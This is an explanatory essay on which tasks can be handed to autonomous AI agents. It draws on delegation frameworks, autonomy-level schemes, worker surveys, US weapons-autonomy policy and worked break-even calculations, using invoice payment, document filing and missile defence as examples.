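# Which tasks can be handed to autonomous AI agents: how task properties set the limits, in civilian work and in weapons

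## What is handed over when an AI agent is given control of a task?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, taking it and observing the result. People increasingly let such systems work without approving each step. Whether this is wise depends partly on the agent and partly on the task: how narrow it is, how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo the error, and whether anyone can tell good work from bad. These are task properties, meaning features of the task and its setting rather than the skill of whatever carries it out.

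An agent that files documents opens each one that arrives at an office, identifies it and moves it to a folder. If a lease ends up among the receipts, somebody will eventually look for it and move it back. An agent that pays invoices compares each bill with the order, decides whether the company owes the money and sends it. If the money goes to a fraudster, the company may not get it back. A missile defence system on a ship or at a base has to detect an incoming missile, tell it apart from everything else in the sky and fire at it, sometimes within seconds. Machines were doing this job long before today's AI agents existed, but letting them do it is the same kind of decision as letting an agent file documents or pay invoices.

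Whether a machine can do a task is an engineering question, separate from whether its operator can tolerate the errors. A company might tolerate the same agent's errors in filing but not in payments. The operator also doesn't always bear the consequences. The crew of a missile battery accepts a risk on behalf of any airliner nearby, so it also matters whether handing the task over is acceptable to everyone affected.

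### Authority, tools and permission

Delegating a task to an AI agent means giving it the task and the authority to act on it, while a person or an organisation remains responsible. Some researchers define delegation more broadly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability. The broader definition suits the framework because it covers chains in which an agent delegates to another agent or to a human worker, and a human worker can answer for a mistake. It is harder to see how a payment agent could, since it has no money to repay a loss and no job to lose. By contrast, under the AI principles restated in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), the department's personnel remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of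 AI.

The authority handed to an agent has two parts, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) calls agency and autonomy. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and an agent's tools limit it. Autonomy is the extent to which developers design the agent to operate without its user's involvement. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

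Autonomous control is also different from capability, which is what a system can do. An agent has autonomous control when it chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one, and however capable the agent is, somebody has to permit this. The Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, is an example. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), the drone can run a whole mission cycle by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator who supervises and can intervene. Yet in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on whether to engage each target. If that description is right, the people fielding the drone give it much less autonomy than it is capable of.

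Feng and colleagues may overstate how separate autonomy and capability are. They propose measuring an agent's autonomy by running it alone on a benchmark task, then adding user involvement round by round until the agent passes a set threshold. The amount of help it needed determines its level. But this measures the least supervision the agent can succeed with, which depends mostly on its capability. Its developer could still permit it more or less autonomy than that. Someone deciding what to delegate can use both facts, but if they confuse the two, they may treat a good benchmark score as permission that nobody decided to give.

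### One task, several functions

Researchers have been asking how to divide work between people and machines since at least 1951, when an American group led by the psychologist Paul Fitts wrote a report on future air traffic control. The report listed eleven statements about which of the two did what better. People were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and computing, and doing many things at once.

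Engineers still cite the list, and de Winter and Dodou (2011) defend it in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They argue that it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that automating a task makes sense only where the machine surpasses the person. Several entries in the human column are now out of date, especially pattern perception and recall. Fitts's group had warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". The list's omissions are a bigger problem. De Winter and Dodou accept that it does not model safety, economic utility or social values, among much else, so it helps in judging whether a machine can do the job better but hardly helps in judging what follows when the machine gets it wrong. Some of the critics they discuss reject the comparison between people and machines altogether. Dekker and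 Woods, for instance, denied that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, arguing that automating one part of a job changes what the remaining person has to be good at.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, ask "which system functions should be automated and to what extent?" They distinguish four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can set each one anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. For an invoice, these are roughly reading the bill, matching it to an order, deciding to pay and sending the money. A cautious company might fully automate the first two, let the agent recommend a decision, and have a clerk make the bank transfer. For the missile, a radar acquires the information and a computer analyses it in almost any arrangement,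 so the argument is about deciding and acting.

They measured the extent of automation on a ten-level scale that builds on earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

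Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the person doesn't respond. If the clerk is at lunch, the system holds the payment at level 5 but sends it at level 6.

A single ladder has its own problems. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, quotes this remark in a 2020 paper hosted by STS Roundtable and objects that one-dimensional levels only represent situations in which more automation must mean less human control. His objection seems right, within limits. An agent that automatically gathers every document about a disputed bill gives the clerk more control over the payment, which the four functions show but the ladder alone does not.

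How a designer divides a task between person and machine can also affect how well the person performs. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control, full automation and partial automation, in which the computer located and identified the target while the pilot kept final control over weapon release. Pilots made more tracking errors under manual control than under either form of automation. On a monitoring task, however, they responded faster under partial automation than under full automation. The paper recommended, on performance grounds alone, that pilots keep control of weapon release. One experiment is weak support for a general rule about weapons, but it is decent evidence that it matters which functions are automated, not just how many.

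### Where the person stands

Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, each named for the role the user plays. Their running example is an agent that researches and writes a report, but the levels apply about as well to paying invoices.

| Level | User's role | What the user controls | Paying invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request | A clerk pays the bills and asks the agent to find an order |
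| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time | The clerk handles disputed bills, the agent prepares the others |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads; the user gives feedback and direction but may have no way to take over directly | The agent plans the payments and asks the clerk about priorities |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for obstacles, credentials and consequential actions | The agent pays, and asks for a signature above a set sum |
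| 5 | Observer | The user can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch | The agent pays everything; the clerk can only shut it down |

The levels are descriptions, not recommendations, but Feng and colleagues match some of them to kinds of work, regardless of how capable the agent is. Level 1 suits high-stakes expert work, where an inaccurate action would have serious consequences. Level 4 suits tasks with many small decisions, where a wrong one does little damage. They suspect that the risks of level 5 outweigh its benefits in most cases. One exception they allow is a closed environment that keeps the agent's actions from affecting the outside world.

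Two adjacent levels can also differ less in risk than they appear to. Feng and colleagues compare a level-5 agent that earns revenue on its own with a level-4 agent that needs a user's approval first. They argue that the two carry similar risks if approval takes only a simple click.

Military debates more often use a shorter set of terms. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves the action or watches to stop it. The terms are clear only when applied to a specific function. An officer who switches on a ship's missile defence and then watches it fire is in the loop for the activation and on the loop for each shot, so two people could describe the same ship differently and both be right. Before the Pentagon revised its weapons policy in 2023, the Washington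 think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the policy did not use the phrase "human in the loop".

Under that policy, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and say that the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and numerous states and scholars share it. But governments and scholars still dispute how much the definition should cover. A weapon meets it even if an operator can override the weapon, as long as the weapon can pick a target and attack without further input. The Pentagon calls such a weapon operator-supervised if its design lets operators step in and end an engagement before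 the damage becomes unacceptable.

Autonomous weapons select their own targets, while semi-autonomous ones engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and prioritise candidates, and time the shot. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security roughly equates "human in the loop" with the semi-autonomous category and "human on the loop" with the operator-supervised one. An interceptor that picks its own targets while its crew watches, ready to stop it, is therefore an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop.

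### The properties of a task

Researchers have proposed several lists of the task properties that should decide how much autonomy to grant. Narrowness is how limited a task is in its goal, its setting and the actions it permits. Sorting documents into ten folders is a narrow task, unlike keeping an office organised. "Single-purpose" describes a system rather than a task, and means that its makers built it for one kind of task, as with a missile interceptor. An agent that pays invoices may well be a general-purpose model that somebody has assigned to that task and given a bank connection, so it has abilities the task does not require.

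Error tolerance is the number and severity of errors a task can absorb before delegating it does more harm than good. Reversibility is how far someone can undo an action's effects, how quickly, and how much money and effort that takes. Tomašev and colleagues count executing a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an external email as irreversible, and drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible. Drafting and sending an email are steps in the same task, so a task's reversibility can change partway through. A payment is easy to cancel before it is sent but often hard to cancel afterwards, which is a good reason to have a clerk check it before it goes out.

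A success criterion is the stated test for whether a task has been done well. Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can check that the result meets that test. Tomašev and colleagues place tasks on a range from easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs and formally verified code, to hard to verify, such as open-ended research. A clear criterion can still be hard to check. "Pay only genuine invoices" is clear, but a good forgery looks genuine to whoever is checking.

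Apart from single purpose, these properties depend on the task's setting, so an action can be suitable for an agent in one place but not in another. Moving a document to the wrong folder does little harm on a shared drive that keeps old versions, but in a court's records on the day of a deadline, it could make somebody lose a case. Shooting down a missile over open sea is a different task from shooting one down over a city, where, as Lundgren and Wood mention, debris can fall on inhabited areas.

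A system's operating domain is the conditions (place, time, weather, inputs) in which engineers have designed and tested it to work. A good record inside the domain is weak evidence about what happens outside it. For this reason, the Pentagon and Feng and colleagues both tie permission to the setting. Under the US directive, a variant of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its intended environment, target set or likely countermeasures differ substantially from those in the original approval. Feng and colleagues propose that a third party issue certificates that cap an agent's level of autonomy for a given set of tools and a given environment. Moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard could invalidate its certificate.

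## Which task properties have been proposed as the test?

Some researchers have asked people which tasks they would hand to an AI system, then looked for the properties that predict the answers. Others have written rules for deciding which tasks are safe to hand over. Both groups use words like "risk" and "trust", so readers can easily mistake a survey of what people want for advice about what is safe.

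In 2017 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published an early list of 21 criteria for judging whether a task suits machine learning, as Spice reported in *Machine Learning Will Change Jobs*. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2018), a suitable task needs no long chain of reasoning and can tolerate some error. Agents now work through long chains of reasoning, so that criterion is out of date. The criterion about error has held up better because it describes the task rather than the machine.

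### What people want to hand over

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, proposed four factors that affect a person's willingness to delegate a task to AI. Motivation covers whether the person enjoys the task, wants to master it or thinks it valuable. Difficulty covers the effort, expertise, creativity and social skill the task requires, and confidence that a person could do it. Risk covers the need to hold someone accountable, the chance that an unpredictable situation causes failure, and the impact of failure. Trust covers how capable the agent seems, whether it seems to share the person's interests, and whether the person needs it to explain itself.

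The researchers tested the factors on 100 tasks drawn from research papers, the media, well-known occupations and daily life. Americans on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, each rated one task and chose how to do it: without AI, with a person leading and AI assisting, with AI leading and a person assisting, or by AI alone. The survey collected 1,000 responses, ten per task. Five treated the task as one the respondent would do themselves, and five as one they would ask someone else to do.

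Trust was the best predictor of willingness to delegate, with belief in the machine's ability correlating at 0.52 for people's own tasks and 0.59 for other people's. People were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skills or creativity. None of the three parts of risk had a statistically significant correlation once Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests they ran. Respondents mostly wanted a person to lead with AI assisting, and the average response did not favor AI alone for any of the 100 tasks.

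But trust is mostly a belief about the agent rather than a property of the task, so the finding is close to the claim that people will delegate what they think the machine will do well. The respondents also disagreed a lot. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.06 for their own tasks and 0.17 for other people's. With five answers per task, the average for any single task is not very reliable.

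The largest of the later surveys is Stanford University's *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025). It covered 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations and 844 tasks from their own jobs, all of which can be done on a computer. Workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do each task if it could do it completely. The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69% of the responses at or above the midpoint, was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers were less keen to give up tasks they enjoyed, or tasks whose automation might put them out of work.

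Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts rate what agents could do at the time, and found that these ratings correlated only weakly with what workers wanted (0.17). They used the two ratings to sort tasks into four zones. Tasks that workers want to hand over and agents can do are "green light", and tasks that agents can do but workers want to keep are "red light". Tasks that workers want to hand over but agents can't yet do are research opportunities, and the rest are low priority. The capability ratings date from early 2025 and are now well out of date. A more lasting problem is that neither rating measures how serious an error would be, so a green light task may still be unsafe to automate.

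In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) had 202 US workers rate how pointless 171 tasks felt. The more pointless a task felt, the more workers wanted AI to do it, and the less human involvement they thought it needed. The tasks rated most pointless included routine work such as processing loan applications. A loan officer may find this work tedious, but an applicant could lose a house because of a mistake, and the survey did not include applicants. Ghia and colleagues accept that a task can feel pointless and still matter, and that they measured how feasible automation seemed to workers, not whether it would work.

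*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 uses of agents at work and at home. Trust again had the strongest association with wanting automation, and consequences for other people also made little difference. After adjustment for trust and the area of life, how much a task affected the well-being of people the respondent cared about had no detectable association with wanting automation. Respondents may still have considered other people, since those adjustments may have absorbed some of that concern. Many respondents said they wanted to divide the task with the agent. One would let an agent find appointment times but wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

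What people do may differ from what they tell a survey. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) observed 73 students doing 16 tasks on a website, such as creating posts and deleting users. Fifty of them had an AI assistant. They sent it an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task and 0.25 per update task, so there was no sign that they held back when an action was destructive. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in use. Dizon and colleagues call the result on risk inconclusive, because counting messages can't show how carefully somebody wrote them. Deleting a made-up user also has no real consequences for a student. Still, their advice to put confirmation steps and undo functions on the agent's side is sensible, since the alternative is to rely on users to restrain themselves.

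Preferences also change over time. *Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Jin and Uchida followed them for three years using the same four factors, and found that people became more conscious of risk as they learned what AI could and could not do. Such changes in public concern don't make a task more or less dangerous.

### Eleven characteristics and what they do

Tomašev and colleagues wrote their list of eleven task properties for people designing delegation systems. They leave the list unsorted, but it is easier to use when the properties are grouped by what they show about failure.

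Complexity, uncertainty and duration help predict whether a task can be handed to an agent. Complexity is how many steps and how much reasoning the task takes, and uncertainty is how ambiguous its inputs, surroundings or chances of success are. Duration matters because, during a long task, a supplier's service may go down or the person in charge may change the instructions, so the original plan may no longer work. Contextuality, the amount and sensitivity of the background information a task requires, also matters. An agent that lacks this information may make mistakes, but sharing it with the agent creates a risk of leaks.

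Criticality, reversibility and constraints help to estimate how bad a failure would be. Criticality is how important the task is and how severe the consequences of failing would be. Constraints are the operational, ethical and legal limits on how the agent may do the task, and breaking them can have serious consequences even if the work itself is good. Cost and resource requirements mainly cover what the task takes to do, including computing, fees, tools and access to data. Access also affects how bad a failure can be, since an agent with the password to a company's main account can lose more than one with a small prepaid card.

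A task's verifiability and subjectivity affect whether anyone will notice a mistake. Subjectivity is the extent to which success is a matter of taste. Nobody can prove that a logo is wrong, for example, so for subjective tasks Tomašev and colleagues propose that a person state their preferences and give feedback over several rounds.

Tomašev and colleagues define trust as the delegator's degree of belief that an agent can do the task within its explicit limits and in line with what the delegator meant. Verification can replace much of this belief. An office that can easily test every result can use an agent it knows nothing about and throw away the bad work. Otherwise, it needs an agent with a strong record or paid human supervisors. Reversibility determines what should happen after a failure. The system can automatically give a failed task to another agent if the task is reversible, but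 it should stop or call a person if the task is irreversible and critical. Tomašev and colleagues would also give agents standing permissions for routine, reversible work. In high-stakes settings, they would grant access only when the agent needs it and for as long as the task lasts, with human approval where appropriate.

Verifiability and reversibility depend on each other. If the bank can't recover a payment, a clerk who spots the mistake on the next morning's statement is too late to fix it. Verifiability also depends on who is checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who decides what to delegate and how hard to check it. In the model, arbitrarily small differences in the ability to verify can lead to sharply different behaviour, and some workers rationally delegate too much and check too little. This result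 is theoretical and was not measured in real offices, but it is a good reason not to give a task the same verifiability score for everyone.

### A matrix for deciding

*HAIF*, the Human–AI Integration Framework (Bara, 2026), provides a table for looking up how much autonomy to grant, based on four inputs. Structuredness is how well defined the inputs, constraints and expected output are. Verifiability is low if checking is subjective or takes deep expertise, medium if it takes effort, and high if it is objective and a machine could do it. The consequence of an error is low if the error stays inside the organisation and can be corrected, medium if it reaches outside the organisation at moderate cost, and high if it causes legal, financial, reputational or safety harm. Demonstrated capability is how well the AI has done on this type of task, rated as unproven, emerging, established or mature.

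| Structuredness, verifiability, demonstrated capability | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high, mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High, high, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High, medium, established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium, medium, emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
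| Low structuredness or low verifiability | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
| Unproven capability | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | AI-restricted |

At Tier 1, a person does the work with AI support. At Tier 2, the AI produces the result and a person reviews all of it before use. At Tier 3, people check a sample afterwards, starting at 20% if they have no earlier data. At Tier 4, the AI works alone within set bounds, and people handle exceptions and carry out audits. "AI-restricted" means the team bars AI from the task. A task with high consequences can't go above Tier 2, and one with low structuredness or verifiability can't go above Tier 1, however good the AI's record is.

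Bara recommends that an AI system complete at least three work cycles at Tier 1, five at Tier 2 and eight at Tier 3 before moving up from each, with a low error rate and no critical errors. A team that works in two-week cycles would therefore take at least 32 weeks to move a system from Tier 1 to Tier 4. Demotion is faster, since any team member can demote the AI without formal approval.

An agent might, for example, sort documents into ten folders on a shared drive. The task is well structured, anyone who opens a document can see whether it is in the right folder, and mistakes stay internal and can be corrected. The agent has no track record yet, so it starts at Tier 1 as a pilot, in which it suggests folders and a clerk does the filing. If its suggestions are good enough for long enough, it moves to full review, then to sampling, and finally to working alone. In a court registry, mistakes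 in the same work have high consequences, so the agent never gets past Tier 2.

Paying invoices is a harder case. The task is well structured if every bill should match an order, but telling a real bill from a good forgery takes effort, so verifiability is medium. The possible harm is financial, so the consequence is high. With these ratings, the matrix bars an unproven agent from the task and allows one with an established record only to assist a clerk. It has no row for high structuredness, medium verifiability and mature capability, so it gives no rule for an agent with a mature record.

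Other rows are missing too. Structuredness, verifiability and demonstrated capability can combine in 36 ways, and seven of those combinations match no row in the table. In the high-consequence column, an unproven AI system also has no way to improve its rating, because it can do so only by doing the type of task in question, and the team is not allowed to use it for that task. A company could get around this by running the agent on last year's invoices and comparing its decisions with what the clerks did. The matrix should include such a step, but it doesn't.

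The categories are also coarse. A mistaken payment of $300 could be rated high, because it is a financial harm, or medium, because it is an external error of moderate cost. For an agent with an established record, the rating determines whether it prepares the payment for a clerk to review or only helps the clerk prepare it.

Bara acknowledges that the numbers are reasoned estimates that still need calibration, and that nobody has tested the framework in the field. Even in the framework's worked example, an invented software team, the ratings and tiers don't always match. The team puts an update to the user documentation at Tier 2, with emerging capability, medium verifiability and medium consequence. For those ratings, the matrix either gives Tier 1 or has no row, depending on how structured the update is. The matrix is best used to make a team write down its assumptions, and the resulting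 tier is best treated as a starting point for argument.

### How finely to divide the job

All of these schemes assume that someone has decided what counts as one task. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell noted in *What can machine learning do?* that some parts of a job may suit machine learning while others do not. The same is true of the parts of a task. Shao and colleagues took their tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, which treats analysing a borrower's finances to determine the risk of a loan as one task. A credit analyst might want to hand over the arithmetic and keep the judgment, but had to give one rating for both.

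The matrix's recommendation changes when invoice payment is split into the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish. The ratings below are plausible for a medium-sized company.

| Task | Structuredness, verifiability, consequence | Unproven agent | Established agent | Mature agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying invoices, as one task | High, medium, high | AI-restricted | Tier 1 | No row |
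| Reading the bill | High, high, low | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
| Matching it to an order | High, high, medium | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| Deciding whether to pay | Medium, medium, high | AI-restricted | Tier 1 | No row |
| Sending an approved payment | High, high, high | AI-restricted | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |

When paying invoices is treated as a single task, an established agent can only assist with it. Dividing the task lets the agent do most of the work while the clerk concentrates on the decision to pay. This is a real gain, and roughly what a careful company would do anyway.

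But rating each step separately can also hide risk. Reading a bill is a low-consequence step only if somebody catches a misread account number before the money goes out. If the clerk who approves the payment assumes the number is right, the money goes to a stranger. The whole job can also fail when every step passes its own check. The agent may read a bill correctly, match it to a genuine order and send the exact sum, even though the company had already paid for that order the week before. Whoever rates a step should therefore count the harm its errors can do in later steps, and someone has to check the finished job as well as the parts.

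Tomašev and colleagues would divide tasks further whenever the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify. Under this approach, which they call contract-first decomposition, nobody delegates work until there is a precise way to check it. This works well for software, where a programmer can test each component, but it is less clear how it would help with deciding whether a supplier is honest, which may not have any checkable parts. They also recognise that each handover takes work to negotiate, specify and check, which for a small task can be more than the task is worth.

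Costs of this kind can make grouping steps together reduce the total cost. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) gives an example of identical steps that each cost √2, or about 1.41, to do by hand. Having AI do k steps in one go costs 2^(k/2). This would be the average cost if each step succeeded about 71% of the time, each attempt at the chain cost 1, and any failure meant starting the chain again. The cost per step is then 1.41 for single steps, 1.00 for pairs, 0.94 for groups of three and 1.00 for groups of four, so groups of three cost least. The formula doesn't include the harm from unnoticed failures. A company that divides its work to minimise this cost could therefore end up with larger tasks than one that divides it to catch errors, and the two would get different answers from the same matrix.

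Microsoft's *Decide when Copilot or an agent is the right tool*, a guide for office workers, also tells readers to break work into subtasks. It describes where to draw the line as a judgment call, and nobody seems to have a better rule.

### Where the schemes agree

Microsoft's guide has four criteria: how repeatable the task is, what happens if the output is wrong, how easy it is to spot and correct mistakes, and how much speed matters. The first three are close to Bara's structuredness, consequence and verifiability, and Tomašev and colleagues have a version of each. All three sources recommend more human involvement when errors are serious. Bara and Microsoft explicitly apply this to capable systems too, Bara through the cap at Tier 2 and Microsoft by keeping budget approval with people even if Copilot could do it.

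The proposals differ more on reversibility. Tomašev and colleagues list it separately, Bara includes it in consequence, and Microsoft combines correcting a mistake with spotting it. Keeping it separate seems better, because a large overpayment to a regular supplier is serious but probably recoverable, while a confidential email sent to the wrong person is easy to spot but impossible to take back. Lubars and Tan didn't include reversibility or the ease of checking a result among their components, so their survey can't show how much people care about either.

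Speed is a less reliable guide. Microsoft counts it in favour of automation, but suggests that a person might keep a task that is too urgent to allow time for review. In missile defence, the lack of time is the main reason to automate, because a crew may be unable to react. Microsoft's suggestion therefore makes sense only where a person could do the task in time.

The agreement between the schemes would be stronger evidence if they were independent, but Bara's tiers and the survey by Lubars and Tan both build on the work of Parasuraman and colleagues, and Tomašev and colleagues cite Lubars and Tan. None of the schemes comes with a trial showing that organisations which follow it have fewer or less serious failures. The shared criteria are sensible mainly because an error matters more if it does more harm, and less if somebody catches it in time. Using them to make a decision requires numbers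 that the schemes mostly leave the user to supply. Bara would promote an agent once its error rate is below the threshold for its tier, but the right threshold depends on how much harm each error does and how many errors someone will catch.

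## How much error can a task tolerate?

An agent that makes mistakes can still be worth leaving unchecked, as long as the mistakes cost less than checking for them. The break-even point depends on six quantities. For a single action, let p be the chance that it is wrong, L the loss if the error stands, d the chance that somebody undoes the error in time, and k the cost of undoing it. Having a person review the action beforehand costs h and catches a share r of the errors.

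An error that gets through costs L if it stands and k if somebody undoes it, so its average cost is:

E = (1 − d)L + dk

Reviewing an action saves r × p × E on average, because review only helps if the action is wrong and the reviewer notices. It pays when this saving exceeds h, which happens once the agent's error rate passes a break-even value:

p > h / (rE)

Suppose a misfiled document costs $5 of somebody's time to find, checking where the agent put a document costs $1, and the checker catches 80% of errors. Checking breaks even when the agent misfiles 1 / (0.8 × 5), or 25%, of documents, so an office would lose money by checking an agent that misfiles one in five.

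Suppose a wrong payment loses $20,000, the company has a 50% chance of recovering the money at a cost of $100, and a check costs $5. An error then costs $10,050 on average, and the break-even rate is 5 / (0.8 × 10,050), or about 0.06% (one payment in 1,600). Reversibility makes a large difference. If the company could recover 99% of wrong payments, an error would cost $299 on average and the break-even rate would rise to about 2%.

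These figures are illustrative, but a catch rate of 80% is plausible. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) cites work from other fields in which human inspectors missed between 16% and 30% of errors.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a similar rule for evaluating software that reads bills and bank statements. Lonkar gives the chance of an error after review as a fixed number rather than a share of the software's errors, which allows for reviewers who introduce mistakes of their own. If 0.1% of entries are wrong after review however good the software is, reviewing software that errs 0.05% of the time does harm even if the review is free.

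### Checking only some of the work

A company can also apply the rule case by case. An agent may be nearly certain about a printed bill from a regular supplier and much less certain about a smudged one from a new supplier, so the company can let the agent handle the first and send the second to a clerk. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of automation in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, ranking cases by how the machine's expected error compared with a person's.

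Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested ways of dividing work between people and AI in an online experiment where people judged whether statements were true. The best policy automated the statements the AI was confident about and left the rest to people. With GPT-4o, the model in the experiment, people handled 45.5% of the statements. They estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, this share would fall to 13.9% and the gain in accuracy over full automation would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Showing people the newer model's assessments and letting them decide every case would give an accuracy of 83.0%, compared with 86.4% under full automation.

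Even a gain of 0.4 points can be worth paying for when mistakes are expensive. This experiment counted every mistake the same, but if each one cost $10,050, the gain would be worth about $40 a case, far more than the price of a check.

A company can also reject a bill automatically. In *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025), which covers a medical version of this choice and assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, review is worthwhile only between two levels of estimated risk. Suppose that rejecting a genuine bill costs $50 in late fees and apologies. With the other figures as before, the company should pay automatically if the chance of fraud is below 0.05%, reject automatically if it is above 90%, and send everything in between to a clerk. If a check cost more than about $50, it would never be worthwhile.

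Combining people and machines may become more worthwhile as the tolerance for error falls. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) calculates that AI with selective human checks would cost 35% less than people alone at a permitted error rate of 5%, and 39% less at 0.01%. The combination would still cost almost three times as much at the stricter limit as at the looser one.

### Compared with a person

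The alternative to an agent is often a clerk, who also makes mistakes. Garza and colleagues pooled error rates from medical data studies published between 1978 and 2008. One person typing in the data got 0.29% of entries wrong, and two people typing it in independently got 0.14% wrong. The error rate was 6.57% when people first had to find the information in medical records.

Filing a document also requires some interpretation, so suppose that a clerk spends $2 of working time on each document and misfiles 6.57% of them. At $5 an error, the clerk costs $2.33 a document, and an unchecked agent that misfiles a quarter of them costs $1.25 if running it costs next to nothing. Few offices would want that agent, and rightly, because the estimate of $5 an error holds only while errors are fairly rare. Once a quarter of the documents are in the wrong place, people stop trusting the folders and every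 search takes longer.

At the median company, 1.5% of payments are duplicate or erroneous, according to APQC's *Percentage of total annual number of disbursements processed which are duplicate or erroneous*, a benchmark covering 1,686 companies. That is 24 times the break-even rate in the payment example. Either these companies check too little or, more plausibly, most of their errors cost far less than $10,050, since a regular supplier will usually return a duplicate payment. At a 1.5% error rate, a $5 check pays for itself only if the average error costs more than about $417.

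The table below uses the original payment figures and adds a clerk whose time costs $10 per payment and who gets one in 1,000 payments wrong. Each amount is the average cost per payment, including losses from errors.

| Agent's error rate | Agent alone | Agent with review | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $5.03 | $6.01 | $20.05 |
| 0.5% | $50.25 | $15.05 | $20.05 |
| 1% | $100.50 | $25.10 | $20.05 |

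The agent alone is cheapest up to an error rate of about 0.06%, the agent with review is cheapest from there to about 0.75%, and the clerk is cheapest above that. Tomašev and colleagues likewise argue that in high-stakes work generally, the cost of monitoring an AI agent can make a person the cheaper choice. They would drop most of the formalities of delegation for short, predictable and unimportant tasks.

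The table counts an agent's error and a clerk's error as equally bad. Raghu and colleagues let a planner give more weight to the machine's errors, perhaps because they are harder to find and correct. Counting the agent's errors double would halve both of its limits, to about 0.03% and 0.37%.

### How much evidence the rule demands

An operator has to infer an agent's true error rate from its record. If the rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher error rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so after n trials without an error, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n.

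An office needs about 12 trials without an error to show that an agent's error rate in filing is below 25%, while a company needs roughly 4,800 to show that an agent's error rate in payments is below 0.06%. A single error would raise the number of payment trials needed to about 7,600.

An agent's error rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. An agent with half the permitted error rate would have only about a 22% chance of getting through 4,800 payments without a mistake. For an 80% chance, its error rate would have to be about one-thirteenth of the limit.

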